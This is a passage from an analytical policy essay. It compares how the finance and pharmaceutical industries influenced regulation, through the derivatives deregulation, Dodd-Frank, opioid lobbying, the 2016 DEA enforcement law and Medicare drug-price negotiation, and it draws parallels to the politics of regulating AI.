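Rubin later told the official inquiry into the 2008 crisis that he had not opposed regulating derivatives, but that the financial industry's strong opposition had been insurmountable. His account is useful because he took part in the events, but it also shifts some of the blame away from him. Born told the television programme Frontline that some of her colleagues resisted because they opposed regulation on principle, and others because they wanted to keep the big banks happy.

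Two facts suggest that industry capture is not the whole explanation. First, Gensler (2010), testifying as chairman of the CFTC, knew of no major country that had directly regulated these markets in nearly thirty years. American bankers could not have lobbied every government, so a belief that professionals needed little supervision may have mattered more than lobbying. The absence of rules elsewhere also made the threat to move abroad more believable. Second, officials did not give the industry everything it wanted. Summers (2000), in *Testimony of Lawrence H. Summers on the Commodity Futures Modernization Act*, supported the bill but strongly objected to clauses that would have exempted privately negotiated deals from the securities laws, because corporate insiders could have used them to profit from secrets.

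The industry probably had the most influence over what officials took as fact. Dealers told the Treasury that contracts were in danger and business was leaving, but no comparable group was telling it every week about the risk of linked failures. In 2010 Bill Clinton said that his advisers had been mistaken about derivatives, and that he had made a mistake by listening to them.

How much harm that advice did is still disputed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the 2000 law "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". One of its main examples was the insurer AIG, which had sold protection on mortgage securities without setting aside capital to pay for it. The government rescued AIG for fear that its collapse would cause others, much as in the invented example. In *Dissenting Statement*, Hennessey (2011) and two fellow commissioners objected to explanations that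 relied on a single cause, such as unregulated derivatives. Kohlhagen (2010), a witness before the commission, went much further, saying that credit derivatives had "absolutely no role whatsoever in causing the financial crisis". Even the commission's majority thought that regulators had often had enough power and had chosen not to use it. Even if Born had won in 1998, the housing bubble would still have burst, though regulators would probably have known more about who owed what to whom.

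### The Goldman Sachs hearing

The public paid close attention to banks after 2008, but that did not automatically produce a strong law. In April 2010 Senate Republicans were blocking debate on the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann 2026), an interview with Culpepper and Taeku Lee, Culpepper says that the bailouts had enraged people but that their anger had since lost its focus. Few voters understood what an investment bank did, or which clause of a long bill would prevent another crisis.

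Senator Carl Levin, the Democratic chair of an investigations subcommittee, gave them something simpler to be angry about. His staff read many internal emails from Goldman Sachs, which had been selling clients mortgage investments that its employees disparaged. On 27 April Levin questioned the bank's executives for eleven hours. Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026) recounts that he asked the chief financial officer, David Viniar, how he felt on hearing that employees had called one investment a "shitty deal". Viniar replied, "I think that's very unfortunate to have on email."

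Republicans gave up their filibuster within days. Culpepper and Lee write that "no-one in Congress changed their minds on the substance of Dodd-Frank", but that opposing it had become too politically damaging. They think the hearing turned a hard issue, on which voters knew they were poorly informed, into an easy one about a bank cheating its customers. Culpepper, Jung and Lee report in *Banklash* that in each of six countries at least 40% of people said they understood financial issues slightly well or not at all. Such people have fewer fixed opinions, so a scandal can change their views more easily.

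The timing fits this account, but the hearing was not the only pressure on Republicans that month. The Securities and Exchange Commission had sued Goldman for fraud on 16 April. Republicans voted to block debate on three consecutive days, starting the day before the hearing, then relented on the evening of the third. Their chief negotiator, Richard Shelby, said he had received assurances about preventing future bailouts. The hearing may have persuaded Republicans to accept terms they would otherwise have refused, or it may only have sped up a deal that was already close. Culpepper also credits Levin with helping to toughen the bill's limits on banks that trade for their own profit, and Shelby's negotiations would not easily explain that effect.

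The law came twelve years after Born's questions and reversed much of what Congress had done in 2000. It required many standard swaps to go through clearing houses and made dealers report their trades, so there was now a mandatory remedy for linked failures.

Scandals do not always work this way. Culpepper and Lee found that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 divided Americans, with 31% of Democrats but only 14% of Republicans blaming a lack of regulation. Prospect's reviewer points out that their best examples are at least ten years old and wonders whether a divided public can still agree on what a scandal means. Their experiments also found little difference between the effect of stories about victims and that of plain accounts of what a company had done, though Lee had a strong hunch that the victims' stories would move people more. Campaigners who want an AI law might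 therefore gain as much from a developer's embarrassing emails as from an account of the people it harmed.

### When attention faded

Congress left many of Dodd-Frank's details to regulators, including those of the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit. In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec examined the agencies' records from before they proposed the rule. Members of the public had sent thousands of letters, but most were copies of a form letter that gave regulators little to use. Banks, their trade associations and their lawyers took part in more than nine in ten of the meetings that agencies logged. Few voters were following the rule by then, and those who wrote in could not argue technical points such as how to define a hedge.

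A count of meetings measures the banks' access but not what they gained from it. The agencies tightened part of the final rule after a new scandal interrupted a period of low public attention, when JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades that it had described as hedging.

Banks had a clearer success in 2014. Dodd-Frank would have made them move some of their swaps business into separate companies without access to federal support. The *New York Times* had reported in 2013 that more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House bill to undo most of this requirement reflected recommendations from Citigroup. In December 2014 Congress put similar wording into a spending bill that it had to pass to keep the government open. If influence is judged by comparing requests with bill texts, this is stronger evidence than almost anything in the record on AI. But Ben Bernanke, while chairman of the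 Federal Reserve, had also doubted that the requirement made banks safer. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the repeal in widely reported speeches, but members who disliked it would have had to risk a government shutdown to stop it.

In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. More than a dozen Democratic senators voted for the change. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015. The bank escaped some of the stricter rules and failed in 2023 with about $200 billion in assets. It had also managed its risks badly, and supervisors had been slow to act on problems they found, so the higher threshold was at most one cause of the failure. Barney Frank, who co-wrote Dodd-Frank, had also thought $50 billion was too low, though he later joined the board of another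 bank that benefited from the change.

Culpepper expects this kind of erosion. He tells Grossmann that governments tend to overadjust after a scandal and that business then slowly weakens the rules. But most of Dodd-Frank survived, including the clearing of swaps. The banks' later victories were on particular clauses and thresholds, where the theory of quiet politics predicts business will be strongest.

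### Lobbying, votes and bad loans

Economists have tested the industry's influence with more data than a history of a single law can use. In *A Fistful of Dollars* (2012), Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel matched lobbying reports with mortgage records from the years before the crisis. Lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules made larger loans relative to borrowers' incomes and sold more of their loans to investors. More loans later became delinquent in areas where these lenders had expanded faster, and the lenders' shares did worse during the crisis.

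The pattern suggests that some lenders lobbied to keep making risky loans. But lenders who sincerely believed house prices would keep rising would also have lent aggressively and resisted rules they thought pointless. The researchers could not fully separate the two motives. The difference matters less to legislators than it may seem, because an honest but overconfident lender would have given them the same bad advice.

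*Wall Street, Capitol Hill, and K Street* (Igan and Mishra, 2014) found that legislators were more likely to switch their position in favour of deregulation when the industry had lobbied more heavily on a bill, and when its lobbyists included the legislators' former employees. Hall and Deardorff's theory, in which lobbyists mostly help their allies, does not easily explain these switches, but lobbyists may have concentrated on members who were already wavering. Neither study measured salience directly. They covered what lenders did and how members voted, and a danger that no bill addressed would not appear in the votes.

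### Losing in public, and learning to campaign

European banks and funds suffered some defeats while voters were angry. Cornelia Woll's *Lobbying under Pressure* (2013) examines the EU's rules on hedge fund managers, which governments adopted after the crisis despite resistance from the industry and from Britain, where most European hedge funds had their offices. The funds had been used to discreet contacts with officials, but those contacts became less useful once their regulation became a public cause, and the funds had to change how they argued.

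Other financial firms adapted more successfully. *Business lobbying under salience* (Kastner, 2018) examines a proposed European tax on financial transactions that was popular with voters and backed by several large governments. The industry made little progress while it lobbied alone. It then recruited companies outside finance, which warned that the tax would raise their costs, and the plan stalled. The German banks in Keller's research had used a similar method, winning looser capital rules by talking about loans to small firms.

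These cases suggest that attention weakens an unpopular industry mainly when the industry has no allies. Technology companies have begun to look for similar partners. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, for example, brought ExxonMobil into its campaign for data centres. A hospital that says a rule would delay a cancer test, or a small manufacturer that says the rule would take away a useful tool, may persuade legislators who no longer want to hear from OpenAI.

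### How far finance resembles AI

Derivatives and AI are both hard for outsiders to understand, and in both fields firms hold much of the information that legislators need. In 1998 senators relied on the Treasury, which relied partly on conversations with dealers, much as committees now rely on AI developers. The warning about London resembles the warning about China, since both make caution seem to benefit foreign competitors and both are hard to check. They differ in that a bank could threaten to move its own business, whereas an AI company warns that somebody else will overtake it.

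The complaint about legal uncertainty resembles the complaint about a patchwork of state AI laws. Both describe a real problem for companies, and both became arguments for restraining regulators before anything had replaced them. The 2000 law also stopped states from regulating private derivatives. Its supporters attached it to a spending bill, a tactic that opponents of Born's questions had used in 1998 and banks used again in 2014. The same tactic failed in 2025 for the moratorium on state AI laws, which had raised concerns about children and musicians, whereas hardly anyone outside finance had held an opinion about swaps.

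Finance also had regulators with legal powers before the argument began. Bankers could win by getting one official to overrule another, and after 2010 they could contest each rule in meetings. The United States has no comparable agency for AI, so companies that want no federal rules only need Congress to do nothing. If Congress creates a regulator in the Commerce Department, as the three main bills would, researchers could repeat Krawiec's count, provided the agency publishes records of its meetings.

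Financial losses are measured in dollars, so economists could connect a lender's lobbying to its unpaid loans. Nobody has a similar measure for biased hiring decisions or for a catastrophe that has not happened. This advantage is limited, because linked failures in finance were also mostly hypothetical in 1998, and economists disagreed about whether they existed.

The largest difference from AI is that bankers did not warn that their products might destroy the economy. An outsider raised the danger to the whole system, and the industry's allies played it down. This supports the expectation that companies will minimise a catastrophic risk, and it fits the investors and developers who call AI catastrophe imaginary. It is a poor guide to Anthropic or OpenAI, whose leaders raised the subject themselves. For them, the November 1999 report is a closer parallel than the fight over Born's questions,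 because it acknowledged systemic risk and proposed a remedy acceptable to the derivatives industry.

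## Pharmaceuticals: opioids and drug prices

Bankers and their allies played down the danger of linked failures, while the makers of opioid painkillers dealt with the danger of addiction by giving legislators another problem to solve. The American drug industry also allows a comparison between quiet and noisy politics, because few voters kept track of the rules on distributing painkillers, but nearly everybody has an opinion about drug prices.

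### An epidemic of pain

Doctors had long reserved opioids such as oxycodone for severe pain from surgery, injuries or cancer. In the 1990s they began prescribing them for back pain and arthritis, encouraged by new medical guidelines, insurers' policies and the marketing of drugs such as Purdue Pharma's OxyContin. By 2016, prescription opioid abuse had killed roughly 165,000 people since 2000, according to federal estimates.

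The Center for Public Integrity's *Pro-painkiller echo chamber shaped policy amid drug epidemic*, an investigation with the Associated Press, describes the Pain Care Forum, a coalition of drugmakers, trade groups and dozens of nonprofits that took industry money. Purdue's Washington lobbyist co-founded it. The forum had no office or website, but officials from the White House and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came to its monthly meetings.

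At its first meeting, in February 2005, the forum discussed legislation for a federal study of pain. The next year it held a Capitol Hill briefing called "The Epidemic of Pain in America" and asked attendees to support a bill by Representative Mike Rogers, the Michigan Republican who called for slowing AI twenty years later. Forum members rewrote the bill, and Congress passed parts of it in the 2010 health care law. The law led to a 2011 Institute of Medicine report, which estimated that more than 100 million Americans had chronic pain. Nearly half the experts who wrote the report had been leaders of groups affiliated with the forum.

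Purdue then gave one of those groups, the American Pain Foundation, $150,000 to promote the findings. In 2012 drugmakers and their allies wrote to senators about a hearing on the report and did not mention overdoses. By 2014 FDA head Margaret Hamburg was citing the 100 million figure in speeches to explain why her agency had to balance overdose deaths against the treatment of pain. Michael Von Korff, whose research contributed to the figure, said it mostly represented people with ordinary pain who were already managing fairly well.

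Internal documents support much of this sequence, so it is better evidence of agenda-setting than almost anything in the record on AI. But it is hard to say how much the forum changed anyone's mind. Rogers said he had worked on pain since he was a state senator, after helping his brother through back surgery, and that donors supported him because he was already "a champion". Hall and Deardorff would expect lobbyists to choose allies this way. Pain was also a real problem, and people on both sides of the opioid debate thought the report raised important points about it.

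Representative Mary Bono, whose family had dealt with opioid addiction, championed that issue but got much less help. She clipped newspaper stories about painkiller abuse from her colleagues' home states, but recalled that they would say "Yeah, yeah, yeah" and move on. Her 2010 bill to limit OxyContin's label to severe pain never received a hearing or a vote. Bono said a Purdue lobbyist threatened to cut the company's funding for state drug-abuse programmes, though the lobbyist remembered the conversation as cordial.

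The FDA also retreated from its 2009 suggestion of mandatory training for doctors who prescribed long-acting opioids. The forum helped generate more than 2,000 comments against new barriers, and the agency settled on optional classes that drugmakers would fund. Its outside advisers voted 25–10 against the weaker plan, but the FDA adopted it, explaining that mandatory certification would have burdened doctors and disrupted care. Elinore McCance-Katz, a former official at another health agency, thought FDA staff "had really bought into the idea" that doctors undertreated pain. If so, this was close to Lukes's third level of power, at which officials sincerely want what the industry wants.

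From 2006 through 2015, forum participants spent over $740 million on federal and state lobbying and gave more than $140 million to political campaigns. Groups that wanted limits on painkillers spent about $4 million. That ratio of more than 200 to 1 overstates the imbalance on opioids because the industry's money covered many other subjects, as the Center for Public Integrity acknowledges.

Some of the lobbying also took place in private. Jennifer Weiss-Burke, who supported a state bill on painkillers, told the Center for Public Integrity that the industry's lobbyists kept quiet at hearings and talked to legislators "one-on-one". A researcher with only the hearing transcripts would have missed those conversations.

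### Who paid the patients' groups

In February 2018 Senator Claire McCaskill, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, published a minority staff report on opioid makers' payments to patients' and doctors' groups. Five companies had given nearly $9 million to 14 groups between 2012 and 2017. Insys, which sold a fentanyl spray, gave the largest sum, $2.5 million, to the U.S. Pain Foundation. Some of the companies told the Center for Public Integrity and the AP that they had set no conditions on the money and had not forced anyone to promote their drugs.

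Both the report and the reply could be accurate. A company that funds a pain patients' group has little need to tell its members what to think about access to painkillers. Its money pays for staff, travel and letters, so legislators hear from the group more often than from the families of people who died from opioids. Patients are also more persuasive than a company. A senator who would criticise Purdue in public may hesitate to argue with someone who has cancer. The industry's payments therefore amplified a sincere concern, and they are not evidence that the concern was false.

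### A law without a recorded vote

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) polices the companies that distribute controlled drugs. If it suspected a company of ignoring suspicious orders, it could issue an order to show cause, which gave the company at least 30 days to defend itself. It could also freeze the company's shipments at once by issuing an immediate suspension order. A 1970 law allowed this when there was an "imminent danger" to public health or safety, but did not define the term.

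The Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act of 2016 defined "imminent danger" as "a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat" of death, serious harm or drug abuse. Robert Patterson, a former acting head of the DEA, later said that harm from a year earlier would not meet this standard.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How the drug industry derailed the DEA's war on painkillers* (2017), which carries a joint investigation by the Washington Post and *60 Minutes*, traces the law to the drug distributors. Linden Barber helped run the DEA's campaign against them before he went to work for the industry in 2011. In a 2014 email, a Justice Department official said Barber "wrote the Marino bill", an early version of the law sponsored by Representative Tom Marino. Industry committees gave at least $1.5 million to the 23 sponsors and cosponsors of the bill's four versions. The chain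 drugstores' association, NACDS, presented the law as a way to protect patients' "legitimate access to medications".

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 17 March 2016. The Congressional Record (2016) shows the majority leader, Mitch McConnell, making the request and then moving to the next item. The House agreed without objection on 12 April, and President Obama signed the bill a week later. LegiScan's *US SB483* (2016) lists no roll call in either chamber. Its summary appears to describe an earlier wording, which would have covered a distributor that should have known its shipments posed "a present or foreseeable risk". A legislator who relied on that summary would not have known that the final text required an immediate threat.

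Opioids were already a well-known issue by then. Obama had given a speech on the epidemic the previous autumn, and Congress would pass a law on addiction treatment that July. But the definition of two words drew little attention, and even legislators who followed the epidemic closely could miss it.

Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the committee that approved the bill, rejected the idea that the industry controlled Congress. In *Oversight of the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act*, Grassley (2017) recalled "little to no fanfare" about the proposal and said he would never have taken it up if the DEA or the Justice Department had objected. But a senior DEA official told the Post that the agency had fought the bill for years and that Congress "would have passed this with us or without us". If the official was right, the DEA's consent was another case of anticipated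 reaction, and Grassley may have mistaken it for agreement.

How much the law mattered is also disputed. The chief judge in the DEA's administrative court wrote that the law made suspending a company "all but logically impossible". But the figures below, from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019), show that the DEA had nearly stopped issuing suspension orders before Congress passed it.

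| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 (law signed in April) | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

The law was signed in 2016, so it cannot have caused the collapse in 2013. Grassley also said suspension orders had increased since the law passed, but they rose from 5 to 10 and then fell back to 6, changes too small to show much. The inspector general considered it too early to judge the law's effect.

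Officials gave the inspector general several reasons for the earlier fall. Two large operations against Florida clinics had ended, a judge had criticised the DEA's evidence, and the agency's investigators and lawyers got on badly. Industry pressure may also have contributed. A former DEA lawyer told the Post that Barber's legal arguments had "put the fear of God into people" at the agency. The inspector general criticised the DEA itself for letting manufacturers produce four times as much oxycodone in 2013 as in 2002.

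### After the broadcast

The 60 Minutes report drew 13.34 million viewers, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ira Rosen on the 60 Minutes Washington Post Opioid Crisis Reporting*. President Trump had nominated Marino to lead federal drug policy, and PBS's *Trump drug czar nominee Rep. Marino withdrawing name* (2017) reports that he withdrew two days after the investigation appeared. McCaskill announced a bill to repeal the law.

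The scandal was as dramatic as the Goldman Sachs hearing, but a House repeal bill died in committee, as LegiScan's *US HB4084* (2017) records. The 2016 definition remains in force, and DEA's *Administrative Actions* quotes it to companies as current law. Congress did raise the fines in 2018 for distributors that failed to report suspicious orders. The distributors lost the most in court, where the three biggest and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay $26 billion to states and local governments.

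Patients' groups helped defend the law. The U.S. Pain Foundation and 31 other groups wrote to Congress that repeal would endanger people in severe pain. They cited a 2013 survey of pharmacists in which about three-quarters of respondents reported three or more delayed or stopped shipments over 18 months, affecting an average of 55 patients per pharmacy. The pharmacists' own association ran the survey, and pharmacists with complaints were probably more likely to answer. Still, the letter and the DEA's earlier consent gave legislators respectable reasons to leave the law alone. Levin's hearing had helped a bill that was already before the Senate, whereas McCaskill had to persuade Congress to repeal a law it had passed without objection.

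### Two decades of drug prices

In 2003 Congress added prescription drugs to Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, and barred the government from negotiating the prices. Voters cared a great deal about the new benefit, but the ban was one clause in a very long bill. The House passed the bill 220–215 before dawn, after leaders held the vote open for nearly three hours. Billy Tauzin, a committee chairman who had helped write it, became head of the drugmakers' trade association, PhRMA, little more than a year later.

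The ban soon became a campaign issue, but outcomes continued to favor the industry. The House voted to repeal it in 2007, but the Senate blocked the bill. In 2009 PhRMA agreed to support President Obama's health reform and contribute about $80 billion in savings, and the final law left the ban in place. Congress did not allow negotiation until 2022, and no Republican voted for it.

The industry lost despite spending heavily on lobbying. Olivier Wouters, a health policy researcher, calculated in 2020 that drug and health-product companies had spent $4.7 billion on federal lobbying from 1999 to 2018, an average of $233 million a year and more than any other industry. OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, counted more than $370 million in 2022, the year the industry lost. At their pace in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together would spend at most $30 million a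 year.

The industry also limited its losses. An earlier House bill, H.R. 3, would have cut prices much further, but a few Democrats refused to support it in 2021. One was Scott Peters, whose San Diego district has many biotechnology companies and who objected that the bill would harm innovation. Under the 2022 law, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2023), negotiation applies only to Medicare, covers only top-selling drugs without generic competition, and lowers a drug's price only after about a decade on the market.

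### "Fewer new drugs"

The industry argued mainly that lower prices would mean fewer new medicines. AI companies make a similar argument about innovation, but for drug prices an independent office estimated the size of the effect.

| Proposal | CBO's estimate of drugs lost over 30 years |
|---|---:|
| H.R. 3, with the deepest price cuts | 59 |
| Build Back Better package, 2021 | 10 |
| Senate bill, July 2022 | about 10 |
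| Law as enacted, August 2022 | 13 |

CBO expected about 1,300 new drugs over those 30 years, so the law would prevent 1% of them. Endpoints News' *CBO projects Senate drug pricing bill would cut the development* and The Hill provide the figures for the earlier bills. The Hill also reports that drug companies and Republicans were attacking Build Back Better for "harming innovation". They were right that the bill would reduce the number of new drugs, but its supporters could cite CBO's estimate to argue that the reduction would be small.

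CBO reasoned that global revenue from new drugs would fall by only 1 to 3%. Critics reply that investors care about profit. If a company expects $100 in revenue and $80 in costs, losing 3% of its revenue cuts its profit by 15%, from $20 to $17. *Investors and executives urge the Congressional Budget Office to adopt changes* makes this kind of objection and says the law has "essentially eliminated" incentives for the earliest funding of some pills for diseases of ageing. Its signatories want every drug to have 13 years before negotiated prices apply, a change they would gain from. *Is the Revised Congressional Budget Office Model of New Drug Development*, from the Office of Health Economics, argues that legislators should not rely on the model at all until researchers have tested it further. The British drug industry's trade association founded that office.

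The early evidence favours CBO. The share of venture capital going to drug companies had not fallen by late 2023, and was rising. But the data did not separate the earliest investments, where the critics expect the damage, and sixteen months is a short time in drug development. FREOPP's *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Is Having a Minimal Impact on Pharma R&D*, from a free-market think tank, estimates that the first ten negotiated prices will lead to 0.62 fewer new drugs.

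In a count of drugs, a cure for Alzheimer's disease also counts the same as a slightly better antacid. CBO has not estimated how the law would affect patients' health, so a loss of 13 drugs could be trivial or serious.

CBO (2025) estimated that a permanent 10% cut in funding for the National Institutes of Health would eventually reduce the number of new drugs by about 4.5%. This is a long-run rate, while the 1% is a 30-year total, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, the estimate suggests that legislators who worry about lost medicines should give research budgets at least as much attention as prices. The frame had directed attention to lower prices, the one cause of fewer drugs that also reduced the companies' revenue.

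Drugmakers have since used a technical clause to win back some of what they had lost, as banks did after Dodd-Frank. The 2025 budget law widened an exemption from price negotiation for "orphan drugs", which treat rare diseases. CBO first estimated that this would cost Medicare about $5 billion over ten years. It raised the estimate to $8.8 billion after concluding that the clause also covered three cancer drugs, including Keytruda and Opdivo, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Expanded price negotiation exemption for orphan drugs to cost Medicare $8.8B*. Members had voted on the clause using the earlier estimate, which was more than 40% too low.

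The argument continues. In July 2026 CBO reported that negotiation and a related rule on price increases had saved less than it expected, and that a cap on patients' costs in the same law had cost much more. It once projected that the three measures together would reduce deficits by $129 billion through 2031, but now expects them to increase deficits. In the House Budget Committee's *Chairmen Arrington, Guthrie, and Smith, React After CBO Confirms Democrats' Drug Pricing* (2026), three Republican committee chairmen blamed the "drug pricing scheme", although CBO attributes the larger costs to greater use of medicines under the redesigned benefit.

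### When companies want noise

The theory of quiet politics roughly predicts what happened with opioids and drug prices. Opioid makers and distributors did well while few people were paying attention, and drugmakers eventually lost the fight over prices. But the theory assumes that companies know more than the officials who regulate them. In *Silent Regulators and Noisy Firms*, Onoda and Benoit examine what happens when an agency has lasting expertise, or when neither side can be sure of the facts. They compared drug regulation in France, Japan and the United Kingdom, using data on the issue's salience and about 150 interviews.

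Onoda and Benoit argue that companies in this position have a reason to make an issue public, because they cannot win the technical argument in private. The regulators, by contrast, want to avoid publicity. Onoda and Benoit find that agencies well protected from private business influence become significantly more vulnerable to political intervention once companies have drawn public attention to a decision. In a public controversy, these agencies are even more exposed than those that had less protection.

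In a hypothetical case, an expert agency refuses to pay for a cancer drug that costs $200,000 and extends life by six weeks on average. The manufacturer cannot fault the calculation, so it helps patients tell their stories to newspapers. The health minister, who has never had to defend the agency's method, now has to explain it to a dying woman's family on television. The agency might have more allies at that point if it had negotiated with companies and politicians all along.

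Something similar happened in the United States over opioids. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had tracked overdoses for years, drafted guidelines against routine opioid prescribing in 2015 and gave outside groups 48 hours to comment. Allies of the drugmakers publicly complained of secrecy and bias, and a House committee demanded documents. Here the regulator used quiet politics against the industry, and the public pressure only delayed the guidelines, which the CDC published in March 2016 after taking more comments. The complaints had some substance, since the CDC revised the guidelines in 2022 after some doctors had used them to cut patients off abruptly.

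Public attention, then, tends to hurt whichever side was winning in private. In drug regulation that side is sometimes the government, so attention does not always weaken business.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies already pay other organisations to speak about risk. This most resembles the Pain Care Forum when an industry-funded group appears to represent someone else, such as patients or small businesses. The resemblance is weaker for Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, which wants more regulation of Anthropic's own product.

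The AI industry also resembles the opioid industry in its control of technical evidence. Forum members helped bring about the study that produced the figure of 100 million, which an FDA commissioner then repeated in good faith. AI developers run many of the tests on their own models and choose which dangers to test for. A legislator could therefore have accurate figures about biological weapons but none about emotional dependence on chatbots.

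AI policy has no counterpart to CBO's estimate of 13 fewer new drugs. When an executive warns that a safety rule will delay a cure or let China take the lead, nobody can tell a committee whether the delay would be a week or five years. An estimate might be wrong, as CBO's sometimes are, but it would give members something to debate besides the executive's claim.

A company must persuade the FDA that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, while no American statute requires approval of an AI model before release. Drug regulators therefore see trial data that the company might prefer to keep private. But the FDA's approval of OxyContin did not settle how widely doctors should prescribe it, which was the subject of the later dispute. If Congress gives an AI agency the power to block models, Onoda and Benoit's findings suggest that developers who lose the technical argument will appeal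 to the public. A popular chatbot has far more users than any cancer drug, so such an appeal could draw more support.

Overdose deaths, like financial losses, are easier to count than most harms from AI, and the CDC could show that they had quadrupled. But legislators ignored Bono's clippings when deaths were already in the tens of thousands, so they can ignore even a large harm that is easy to count.

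Even mandatory reporting can fail to produce a usable count. About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to report suspicious opioid orders to the DEA, but most sent their reports to field offices, which never entered them in the national database. The inspector general found that the database held reports from only eight companies. Legislators will learn just as little from the incident reports that California and New York now require from frontier AI developers unless someone collects and reads them.
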